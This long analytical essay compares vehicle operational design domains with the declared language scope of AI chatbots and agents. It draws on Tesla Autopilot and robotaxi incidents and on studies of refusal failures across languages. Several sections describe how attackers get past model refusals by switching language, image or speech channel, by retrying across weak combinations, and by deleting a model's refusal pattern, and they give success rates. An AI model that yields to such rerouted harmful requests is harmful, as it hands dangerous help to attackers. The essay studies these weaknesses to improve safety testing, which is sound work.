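There are other possible explanations. A developer that lists only English may still have used other languages in its safety training. Cantonese is also an easy case. It shares much of its vocabulary with Mandarin, which one of the developers officially supports, and the Cantonese test covered only private information and intellectual property. Refusals probably transfer much more easily from Mandarin to Cantonese than from English to Telugu.

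Claude Mythos Preview had stronger results, giving harmless responses to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, with minimal differences across the seven languages. Its failure rate varied much more by subject and was above 25 percent for illegal and controlled substances. So safeguards can be about equally good in several languages. But Anthropic chose which languages to test and may well have trained the model's refusals in them, so the results provide little evidence about the languages it left out.

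A modest difference in the rate of acceptable replies can be a large relative difference in the rate of failures. Suppose a model gives acceptable replies to 90 percent of prompts in English and 78 percent in another language. Its failure rate is then more than twice as high in the other language, at 22 percent compared with 10 percent in English.

The carry-over probably closes most of the gap for ordinary users. Someone who asks an unwise question in Malay will usually get a reply about as responsible as the English one. The carry-over closes less of the gap for attackers, who can pick the weakest combination of language and request, and the institutes found the weakest safeguards in prompts that tried to get around a model's rules. The tool-call results are worse, because refusals often didn't carry over from one form of output to another, even within a single conversation.

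A developer can reasonably expect some protection in an untested language, but it shouldn't add the language to the safeguarded range on that basis.

### Driver assistance outside its stated conditions

Robotaxis fit the fourth assumption because the company keeps control of them. But the owner of a car with driver assistance may be able to switch the system on where the manufacturer says it shouldn't run.

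On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2020 report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla's owner's manual limited Autopilot to highways with controlled access and no cross traffic. The five miles of road around the crash had 34 intersecting roads and driveways.

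The car did not enforce the manual's limits on where to use Autopilot. Drivers could activate it on any road with adequate lane markings, and this driver did so about ten seconds before the crash, at 69 miles an hour. For the last 7.7 seconds, the system detected no hands on the steering wheel. It gave no warning, because at that speed the first one would have come after about 25 seconds.

A similar crash had killed a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, in 2016. NTSB found that the system's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the automation in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance. In 2017 the board made three recommendations that bear on the design domain:

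- Tesla and five other manufacturers should add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions for which they were designed (H-17-41).
- The same manufacturers should find better ways to detect whether the driver is paying attention, and alert drivers who aren't (H-17-42).
- The regulator, NHTSA, should develop a method to verify that manufacturers have added the safeguards (H-17-38).

The board judged the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable. Tesla did not officially respond to either recommendation addressed to it. During a later investigation, it told the board that design domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

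SAE International's definitions give Level 2 systems a design domain, so Tesla was wrong about the standard. Its point about responsibility is more serious, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car at all times, and an attentive driver could have braked for the truck in Delray Beach. But the NTSB and other researchers have found that people are poor at supervising automation that seems to be working. Autopilot worked well enough on ordinary highways for a driver to trust it, and then it failed to respond to a truck crossing its path. Drivers would have been less tempted to use the system outside its domain if it had driven badly everywhere there.

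An AI developer might make the same argument about a list of supported languages and let users decide whether to go beyond it. That is fairly reasonable for a bilingual person who can check a translation, but it doesn't work for misuse, because the person deciding is the one who wants the harm.

### What regulators did about it

NHTSA replied to the third recommendation that it had "no current plans" to develop a way to verify the safeguards, but would act if it found a pattern of safety defects. NTSB classified this response as unacceptable and listed NHTSA's failure to develop such a method as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021 that she was "deeply concerned" at the company's inaction.

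By then NHTSA had opened an investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded many of them, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total. Of these crashes, 109 had good enough data to tell how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it had been visible for at least five seconds.

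Another 145 crashes involved a loss of grip, for example on wet roads. Tesla's manual had warned against using Autopilot in bad weather with poor visibility, but as on the Florida highway, it was up to drivers to follow the warning. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with very loose limits on using Autopilot.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had built with Autopilot, to update their software. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the update addressed the use of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, outside controlled-access highways, and could eventually suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it. The update appears to have increased supervision of use outside the domain without preventing it,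 which is less than the NTSB had asked for in 2017.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. It also records Tesla's statement that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse it. By July 2025, Tesla had updated 98.6 percent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), but that figure doesn't measure whether the update worked.

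In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation of nine crashes involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which also requires constant supervision. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that the software had failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor visibility when its cameras weren't detecting hazards. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

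Ten years after the Williston crash, a written limit that the car doesn't enforce is still causing problems, even in an industry with a regulator, crash data and mandatory recalls. AI developers who publish a list of languages work with much less oversight and incident data.

The board's first recommendation would also be easier to follow in a car than in a chatbot. Cars with Level 2 systems can already determine what kind of road they are on, as NTSB pointed out, so a manufacturer could prevent Autopilot from starting on a road with cross traffic. The chatbot equivalent would be to block messages in languages outside the safeguarded range. Unlike a shorter list, this would reduce the misuse hazard, but it would also turn away ordinary speakers of those languages, whereas a driver who can't switch on Autopilot can still drive the car.

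## Stopping a car and refusing a request

When a driverless car can't handle a situation, it is supposed to stop, and the design domain relies on that stop being safer than driving on. This is usually true for the people inside the car, but less reliably true for everyone else on the road.

### Stopping as a hazard

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) begins with reports that robotaxis in San Francisco were getting in the way of emergency services. Often the cars had stopped in place to avoid a crash in a situation they couldn't handle. Emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74, including a collision with a fire truck. Nobody showed that any of these cases had injured a person, but crews lost time and attention they needed for the emergency.

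Safety standards don't deal well with harmful stops. ISO 26262 covers only harm to people caused by malfunctions, meaning behavior that departs from the design. A car that blocks an ambulance because its software correctly followed a rule to stop has not malfunctioned. Koopman and Widen want a wider definition of loss that includes harm to society. They would also require vehicles to obey certain constraints regardless of the calculated crash risk. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, or stay off a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

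Leaving the lane can be dangerous too. In one case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. The side of the road is normally a better place to stop, but this car should have stayed where it was.

Koopman and Widen also object to safety cases that cover only a stated environment. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a driverless car has no pilot, so the system itself has to refuse to start outside its domain and respond acceptably when a downpour arrives despite a sunny forecast. Koopman and Widen therefore leave the environment out of their definition of a safety case, so a company could not excuse a dangerous stop by pointing out that the car was outside its domain.

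Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the same mistakes as robotaxis. But one driver's mistake usually stops one car, while robotaxis that share software and communications can stop together. One group was stranded after a concert overloaded the local phone network. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster knocked out traffic signals.

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask the company for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor heard Waymos were blocking some emergency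 vehicles and asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the road.

A few months later, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

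### The storm of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, 58.7 millimeters of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, close to the average for all of November. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service shortly after 11.

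Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger sat at a flooded intersection for half an hour while other drivers honked, until Waymo staff remotely moved the car to the right-hand lane. Another passenger said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support.

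Stopping may still have been the right choice for the passengers. Barmann also reported that firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater that morning. Waymo's spring recall had dealt with the opposite problem, cars that drove into deep water. It isn't clear whether the changes the company made afterward contributed to the November stops.

The writer at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society who separates "attainable" from "expected" stops gives the example of a blizzard that makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Stopping in the lane is then all that anyone could expect of a car. But on Oak Street other vehicles were still getting through, so by the writer's standard the Waymo car should have been able to leave the lane, unless the water or traffic around it made that impossible. Stopping in the lane may have been the best its driving system could manage.

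Waymo resumed service the next day. It paused again at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, before the next storms, and told the public that "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The second pause was much easier to carry out, because a car that hasn't left the depot can't block a lane. People who wanted a ride still had to find another, but the mayor was already urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel.

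### Why refusing is easier than stopping

A chatbot that refuses a request is roughly like a car that never left the depot. It doesn't have to slow down or find a place to pull over, and a million simultaneous refusals don't block anyone's way. The analogy with vehicles fails here too, but this time the chatbot has the easier problem, so an engineer who carried over a car maker's worries about fallback would overestimate how hard it is for it to stop.

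A small exception arises when a reply appears on the screen as the model writes it. If a filter cuts off an answer about a painkiller after "Take two tablets every four hours" and before "but no more than eight a day", the user has half an instruction, which may be worse than none. The developer can avoid this by checking the whole reply before showing any of it, though the user then has to wait a little longer.

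### Trying again

A vehicle's fallback usually aims for a "stable, stopped condition". When a car stops at a flooded street, the street stays flooded however the passenger rewords the request. A refusal is not very stable, because the user can send the same request seconds later in another language, or as a photograph or voice message.

Suppose a model refuses a particular harmful request at the following rates, which are invented:

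| Form of the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Typed English | 99% |
| Typed French | 97% |
| Typed Swahili | 95% |
| Photograph of English text | 90% |
| Spoken Swahili | 80% |

Someone who asks once in typed English has a 1 percent chance of success. If the five outcomes are independent, someone who tries all five forms has about a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). At half a minute per try, all five tries take two and a half minutes.

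The developer could make the refusal last longer, for example by suspending an account after two refused requests. This lowers the chance to about 4 percent for someone who starts at the top of the table, but someone who already knows the weak spots and starts at the bottom still has a 28 percent chance. A suspended user may also be able to open another account or switch to another company's model.

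Suspensions would also catch some honest people, such as the nurse who rewords a legitimate question about overdoses after a refusal.

### A refusal in an emergency

A refusal does the most harm when the user needs help quickly and has no other way to ask for it. Suppose a woman who recently moved to Germany speaks Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and knows little German or English. Her small son has drunk drain cleaner, and the chatbot on her phone has a declared scope of 40 languages that doesn't include Tigrinya.

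1. She types in Tigrinya, "My son drank drain cleaner. Should I make him throw up?" The correct answer is no, because the chemical can burn his throat again on the way up, and she should call 112.
2. The language check correctly finds that Tigrinya is off the list, and the chatbot declines. As far as the developer can tell, every part of the system has worked.
3. The refusal is in English. She spends a minute working out that it isn't advice.
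4. She tries again with the English words she has: "son drink water pipe clean". English is on the list, so the message passes the check. The chatbot replies that water from a clean pipe is normally safe for children.
5. She doesn't believe this, so she has to rely on her own judgment, and she may make him vomit.

Because of the refusal, she switched from a language she writes well to one she writes badly. The language check can't detect this because it only identifies the language of each message. The developer's logs would show a correct refusal followed by an ordinary English conversation.

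Whether the chatbot should have answered in Tigrinya depends on how good its Tigrinya is and on what the mother would do without an answer. Suppose that 30 percent of parents in her position would make the child vomit if they got no advice. Suppose also that the chatbot's Tigrinya answers are right 90 percent of the time, useless 6 percent of the time and dangerously wrong 4 percent of the time, and that parents follow any clear advice. If a useless answer has the same effect as no advice, answering leads to harm in 4 + 0.06 × 30 = 5.8 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for refusing.

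The result reverses for a model that barely knows the language. If 5 percent of its answers are right, 55 percent useless and 40 percent wrong, answering leads to harm in 56.5 percent of cases, and refusing is much safer.

The developer could instead show a short message, written in advance by a human translator, that tells the parent to call 112 and ask for an interpreter. This is a better way to refuse, just as the shoulder is a better place to stop a car than a traffic lane. If 80 percent of parents follow the message and get good advice, harm falls to 6 percent, however bad the model's Tigrinya is. The developer would need a check that recognizes Tigrinya, which shares its script with Amharic. If the check can't tell the two apart, the chatbot could show the message in both languages.

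### An agent halfway through a task

A chatbot usually refuses before it has done anything, but an agent may have already changed files, sent messages or spent money by the time it encounters something it can't handle.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has read and concluded from what it has changed in the outside world. The paper sorts actions by how fully their effects can be corrected. Reading a calendar changes nothing, so it never needs undoing. Some actions have no exact reverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable. Others are irreversible or would cost too much to repair.

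Suppose a clinic has to close on Tuesday and asks an AI agent to move 60 appointments to Thursday. The agent cancels all 60, texts the patients and then books new times one by one, reading each patient's file as it goes. After 25 bookings, it opens a file containing a photograph of a handwritten note in Tigrinya, an input that neither the clinic nor the developer expected.

If the agent stops there, 35 patients have no appointment. If it ignores the note and books Thursday, it may miss an instruction to see this patient by Monday. Restoring the old appointments wouldn't help because the clinic will be closed, and the agent can't unsend the texts. The agent should probably book the other 34 patients and leave this one to the receptionist, but it can do that only if its developer has planned for a partial stop.

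The order of the steps matters a lot. If the agent had booked each new time before canceling the old one and sending the text, the same stop would have left the receptionist 35 untouched calendar entries to deal with. The developer can design the task so that the agent can nearly always stop safely, much as a robotaxi company can prefer roads with shoulders.

Even stopping an agent takes some care. When a user changes an instruction, the server may cancel the old run while some of its output is still waiting to be sent. The method in *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws the old run's permission to publish, then shuts it down. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. If an agent has sent 60 texts when it is canceled, this method keeps it from sending another but does nothing about the 60 already sent.

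Several research systems try to undo what an agent has already done. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. *DART* (2026) lists three risks of undoing actions: the system may target the wrong failed step, erase finished work that came later, or try to reverse something irreversible. An agent can cause harm while trying to undo its actions, like the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

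If a partial undo looks unsafe, DART reruns the whole task, which the paper calls always safe though wasteful. That seems to assume that repeating an action does no damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes a failure in which an agent repeats irreversible actions after a restart. At the clinic, a rerun could text all 60 patients twice. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. These are mostly research systems, so commercial agents may do better.

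An agent can also pause and ask a person what to do, which often works well. But a single unexpected condition can make thousands of agents ask for help in the same hour, and Waymo's backlog in December 2025 shows the risk of relying on this approach.

The table compares the three kinds of system.

| System | Cost of stopping | Does stopping end the episode? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
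| Car in traffic | Can be high: blocked lanes, delayed ambulances, stranded passengers | Usually, once the car is off the road, though staff may have to move it | Passengers, other road users and emergency services |
| Chatbot | Close to zero for most requests, high for a few | No, the user can try again in seconds | The person who needed the answer |
| Agent in mid-task | Low before its first action, then depends on what it has changed | Not always: messages already sent keep having effects, and a restart may repeat them | The user, and people who never dealt with the agent |

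Regulators have begun to shift some of the burden of stopped cars to the companies that operate them. California requires these companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The state will also fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. These rules give companies a reason to improve how their cars stop. Chatbot developers have less reason to improve refusals, since a person who gets no answer in Tigrinya may stop using the product, and most safety tests would count the refusal as a success.

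## Which parts of the concept can be kept, and how to restate them

The five assumptions behind the design domain hold only partly for general-purpose models, but some working habits of vehicle engineers don't depend on them.

### What carries over

Vehicle engineers tie safety claims to stated conditions, and AI developers can do the same. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for harmful text that the Singapore government uses, and lists its supported languages as English, Chinese, Malay and "partial Tamil". An agency that serves Tamil speakers can see from this list that it may need another safeguard. If the developers had only called the filter multilingual, the agency might have learned of the gap from a complaint.

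Test results for one condition are also weak evidence about another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open-weight models on 200 harmful requests in English and in translations into up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7 percent of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0 percent in English and 5.3 percent in translation, and Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5 percent in both. The English results alone didn't show whether a model would comply more or less often in other languages. A developer that adds a supported language therefore needs new tests in that language, just as a robotaxi company that adds snow to its operating domain needs new test miles in snow.

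A company can also narrow a system's scope as soon as something goes wrong, as Waymo did on the day one of its cars failed to stop for a flooded road. A chatbot developer can often do this faster. If it learns that photographs of handwriting get past the model's refusals, it can switch off photo uploads within hours.

For agents, the developer can narrow the scope in smaller steps. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that sets how independently the agent may act, which tools and actions it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. An agent that receives instructions in a poorly tested language could keep its permission to read a calendar but need a person's approval before it sends a payment.

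All of this requires the developer to control the running system. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can't switch anything off on their computers.

### Two documents in place of one

Passengers can use a vehicle's design domain to see where they can ride, and engineers can use it to see which conditions to test. One list can serve both purposes because a robotaxi doesn't take anyone beyond it. A general-purpose model needs a separate document for each purpose.

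The operating scope is for ordinary users. It lists languages and channels, with the failure rate for each, the model version and the test dates. The developer measures these rates with exposure-weighted tests, which sample subjects and phrasings roughly as often as people use them.

It should also tell users what happens outside the list. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a template in which the developer argues that a system is safe enough inside its operating context and, as a separate claim, that it remains safe enough outside it. For a chatbot, the second claim might rest on a warning about unreliable answers and on prewritten emergency messages like the one for the Tigrinya-speaking mother.

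The threat model is for assessing misuse. It has to describe the attackers and cover every input the AI model can understand, whether or not the developer declares it, and it reports the worst result instead of the average.

Nobody can list all the languages that users might invent, but the developer can report how much testing it did and what it found. For example, it could report that four testers each spent 100 hours trying ciphers, mixed languages and invented languages, along with their results. This is weaker evidence than a failure rate, but it lets a reader judge how thoroughly the developer tested.

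### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a developer says its general assistant is "safe for use in English, French and Spanish text". The assistant also accepts photographs and speech, and it can follow 60 languages. The operating scope could read as follows, with invented figures:

> Version 4 gives a harmful or seriously wrong answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to typed messages, in each of English, French and Spanish. Reviewers tested each language separately on messages from July to September 2026. They did not test photographs, speech or other languages, and the assistant shows a warning when it detects these.

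The threat model could include this claim:

> A person with a free account, translation software and no special skills, who tries a request up to 20 times, gets useful help with a serious crime less than 5 percent of the time. This holds in the weakest language and channel that Version 4 can understand.

Gathering the evidence for the operating scope takes fairly little work. By the rule used for road miles, each language needs about 3,000 replies without a failure, so the three languages need about 9,000. Reviewing those at a minute each would take about 150 hours.

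The developer has to test each language separately, for the same reason that a fleet needs separate test mileage in heavy rain. Within each language, the test messages should match real use. If a fifth of Spanish messages concern health, about a fifth of the Spanish test messages should too. Reviewers should also count the harmless questions that the assistant refuses, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would pass.

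Testing against the threat model takes far more attempts. If the 20 tries are independent, each must succeed less than 0.26 percent of the time, or about once in 390. To support a rate that low, testers need about 1,170 attempts without a success in each condition. Sixty languages across typed text, photographs and speech make 180 conditions, which would take about 211,000 attempts and 3,500 hours of reviewing. Mixed and invented languages would add more conditions.

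Test results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, show how much the two documents can differ. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) gave the model 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. It answered unsafely 0.60 percent of the time in English, 1.55 percent in French and 2.90 percent in Spanish, an average of about 1.7 percent. The rate was 33.65 percent in Slovenian and 34.55 percent in Latvian. Harmful requests translated into Latvian would therefore get unsafe answers about 20 times as often as the average for the three declared languages suggests.

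Even the English figure would miss the rewritten target. If the tries are again independent, 20 tries at 0.60 percent each give about an 11 percent chance of at least one success.

Testers can easily underestimate the risk in the second document:

- **They may only translate English prompts.** Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote versions with local details, such as the name of an extremist group in the country concerned. Of the failures that appeared with only one kind of prompt, about 45 percent appeared only with the local details.
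- **They may try one wording.** In the same study, testing a single choice of words for each request template would have missed about half of the templates that could draw out a harmful answer.
- **They may count confusion as safety.** *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful text inside images succeeded much less often in scripts other than English. The models rarely refused it, however, and seem to have had trouble reading it. Testers should record such cases separately.

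### Extending the safeguards

Llama-3.1-8B understands some languages in which it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Its developer could extend the safeguards, block inputs they don't cover, or reduce what the model can do.

Extending safeguards to languages other than English takes training data, which is scarce partly because models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful words in each prompt with neutral placeholders, had a model translate the rest, and then replaced the placeholders with words in the new language. Using innocent words instead produced matching harmless requests, which help train a model not to refuse too often. From 2,500 English prompts they made more than a million in 44 languages.

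They then trained several small models on this material. The table shows results before and after training, in percent.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | School math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
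| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

The training made three of the four models much better at refusing harmful requests; the fourth, Apertus-v1.5, was already fairly good. All four lost 7 to 16 points in math. The researchers suspect this was due to the general training material they mixed in and the aggressive way they changed the models' weights, so a developer with more time might get a smaller loss. Olmo refused about a fifth of the harmless requests afterward. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked.

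These models also improved in languages that were not in the training data, by nearly as much as in those that were. Other studies found that less of the improvement carried over. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained a version of Llama-3.1-70B with its refusals removed. After training in English alone, it answered 0.05 percent of harmful prompts in English but an average of 9.06 percent in six less widely used languages. After training in all 12 languages, the average for those six was 0.77 percent, and general knowledge scores fell by less than one point.

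*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-8B answered about 95 percent of harmful prompts in Swahili, and that two standard training methods left that figure almost unchanged. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety data in languages with plenty of material can't reliably protect languages with less, unless developers add some data in the latter.

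The disagreement may arise because 44 training languages include a close relative of most others. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Either way, a developer should measure the carry-over rather than assume it.

Some safety methods cost less because they don't retrain the model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reduced harmful answers by adjusting some of a model's weights, and largely preserved its reasoning and knowledge. A developer can also add a filter and leave the model unchanged. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter meant for 100 languages but trained on only 13, which represent groups of similar languages.

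Filters have the same weakness as models, though. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of filters for African languages, found the highest scores in English, up to 98.56 out of 100, and warns that such scores give a "deceptive ceiling" for less widely used languages. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that models often miss unsafe prompts that aren't in English. Its own filter scored 0.8872 on multilingual prompts, where 1 means no missed unsafe prompts and no false alarms. If the filter missed as many unsafe prompts as it raised false alarms, it would miss about 11 percent of unsafe prompts, and about 11 percent of its alarms would be false.

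### Blocking undeclared inputs

None of these studies tested blocking, but the results of Krasnodębska and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer than 4 percent of harmful prompts in seven languages: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Polish. If its developer accepted only those languages, an attacker's best choice would be Portuguese, at 3.55 percent, instead of Latvian, at 34.55 percent. That is a reduction of almost 90 percent without retraining.

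People who write in Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian would be unable to use the assistant for anything, including recipes and homework.

The developer would also have to use test results to choose which languages to block. Accepting only the six languages that the researchers class as having plenty of training data would turn away Polish speakers, although the model answered a smaller share of harmful prompts in Polish (2.25 percent) than in Portuguese.

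The block depends on a language check. The check in the earlier invented example misses 5 percent of out-of-scope messages. If those misses were random, the success rate in Latvian would fall to about 1.7 percent. But attackers could reword or disguise a message until it got through. The check would also block some ordinary messages by mistake.

A narrower block could cover only dangerous subjects in languages where safeguards are weak. But the filter would then have to detect those subjects reliably in Latvian, for example, so the developer would still have to extend safeguards to those languages.

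Blocking makes most sense as a temporary measure while the developer works on a better solution, or for channels and tools that few people need. A bank that switches off spoken payment instructions for a month inconveniences its customers, but they can still type them.

### Reducing what the model can do

A model that doesn't know how to do something dangerous can't explain it in any language, or in a photograph or a voice message. Training a model to refuse usually leaves the knowledge in place. People can weaken the refusals by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding the pattern that distinguishes them, and deleting it. This alteration raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-70B answered from 3.01 to 67.93 percent on average across 12 languages, but lowered its general knowledge score only from 73.37 to 72.97, according to Krasnodębska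 and colleagues.

Removing the knowledge itself is harder. McDermid and colleagues report that an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework listed preventing access to a model's dangerous capabilities as the strongest control, but also as an open research problem.

The math losses in the table above suggest what happens when a reduction misses its target. Llama-3.1-8B solved 15.5 fewer problems out of every 100, though school math probably has little to do with the harmful requests. Such a loss affects every user, in every language. Even a well-aimed reduction would affect some honest people, since a pharmacist and a poisoner may need the same facts.

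A developer could instead make the model worse at Latvian, for example by training it on less Latvian text. That would hurt Latvian speakers about as much as blocking the language does, and the next, more capable model might learn it anyway.

For most languages, extending safeguards is the best of these options, because it reduces misuse without turning anyone away. Reducing the model's knowledge is justified only for the few subjects where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, such as making a pathogen more contagious.

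### Assessing the use or the model

The two documents draw on opposite sides of a dispute about how to assess general-purpose AI. Khlaaf and the York group start with a particular use, while developers of the most advanced models mostly start with what a model can do.

Khlaaf would probably object to the second document. She considers threat modeling a security tool that is poorly suited to measuring the harm a system does, and says the scores security engineers use to rank threats are subjective and measure vulnerabilities rather than harms. Her objection is fair if a threat model counts only how often someone gets past a filter. The developer can address it by counting how often the system gives useful answers to dangerous requests, which is closer to the harm. Khlaaf does accept threat modeling as one part of a larger safety assessment.

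The best reason to assess a particular use is that some dangers appear only in that use. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can harm the patient. The system recommended large, sudden changes in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the researchers changed its training, the figure fell to 8 percent. A general test of medical knowledge could easily have missed this hazard, because it came from how one dose followed another.

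Context also matters for misuse. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that explains how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone has the intention and the materials.

The best reason to assess the model is that only its developer is in a position to look for certain dangers. A hospital that buys a model to draft discharge letters has no reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it couldn't stop the stranger anyway. The developer can test for this before release and change the model for everyone.

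Habli and colleagues think capability-based assessment conflicts with long-established safety practice, but they accept that some abilities, such as undermining human oversight, are worrying in any context. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and to assess the remaining risks once the context is known.

Language complicates both assessments of a single deployment and assessments of a model across all uses. An assessment of a French clinic's internal assistant can reasonably concentrate on French and the languages the clinic's patients speak, but it provides little evidence of how the underlying model will behave for other people. Developers who assess a model across all uses often present the results as independent of context, but if they test only in English, they have assumed a context without stating it. Olmo-3.1-32B would have looked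 almost perfect in an English-only test.

### Comparing misuse to a burst engine

Aviation engineers have an alternative to the design domain called a "particular risk", which is a failure whose effects reach far beyond the part that failed. McDermid and colleagues' standard example is an engine that breaks apart and throws fragments through its casing, cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They suggest that the dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's framework, such as help with biological threats, are best understood as particular risks.

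In one respect, a burst aircraft engine is a better analogy for misuse than weather is. Aircraft designers have to plan for a burst engine whatever routes the aircraft is approved to fly. Similarly, an AI developer has to plan for requests for help with a weapon in any language.

The practice of using more than one protection, and checking that a single cause can't defeat several at once, also carries over. McDermid and colleagues warn that two AI models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. If a chatbot's refusals and its filter were both trained mostly on English, a request in Latvian may get past both.

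Attackers look for the language in which a system is weakest, whereas engine bursts happen regardless of how exposed an aircraft's fuel lines are, and engineers can estimate how often they happen. The comparison with engine bursts shows why a developer should test beyond its declared scope, but the developer still needs a description of the attackers to know how hard to test.

### How the EU AI Act divides the same ground

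As of May 2026, Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defined "intended purpose" as the use that the provider of an AI system intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". This is close to a design domain, and a provider could include languages and channels among the conditions.

The definition of intended purpose covers sales materials and technical documentation as well as the manual. A company that lists three languages in its manual but advertises an assistant that "speaks 100 languages" may have widened the intended purpose to all 100.

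The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. ISO 21448, the vehicle standard, uses the same phrase but excludes deliberate abuse. The Act's definition does not exclude it. Researchers have published evidence that people can get past refusals by changing languages, so a provider would have some difficulty arguing that such misuse was unforeseeable.

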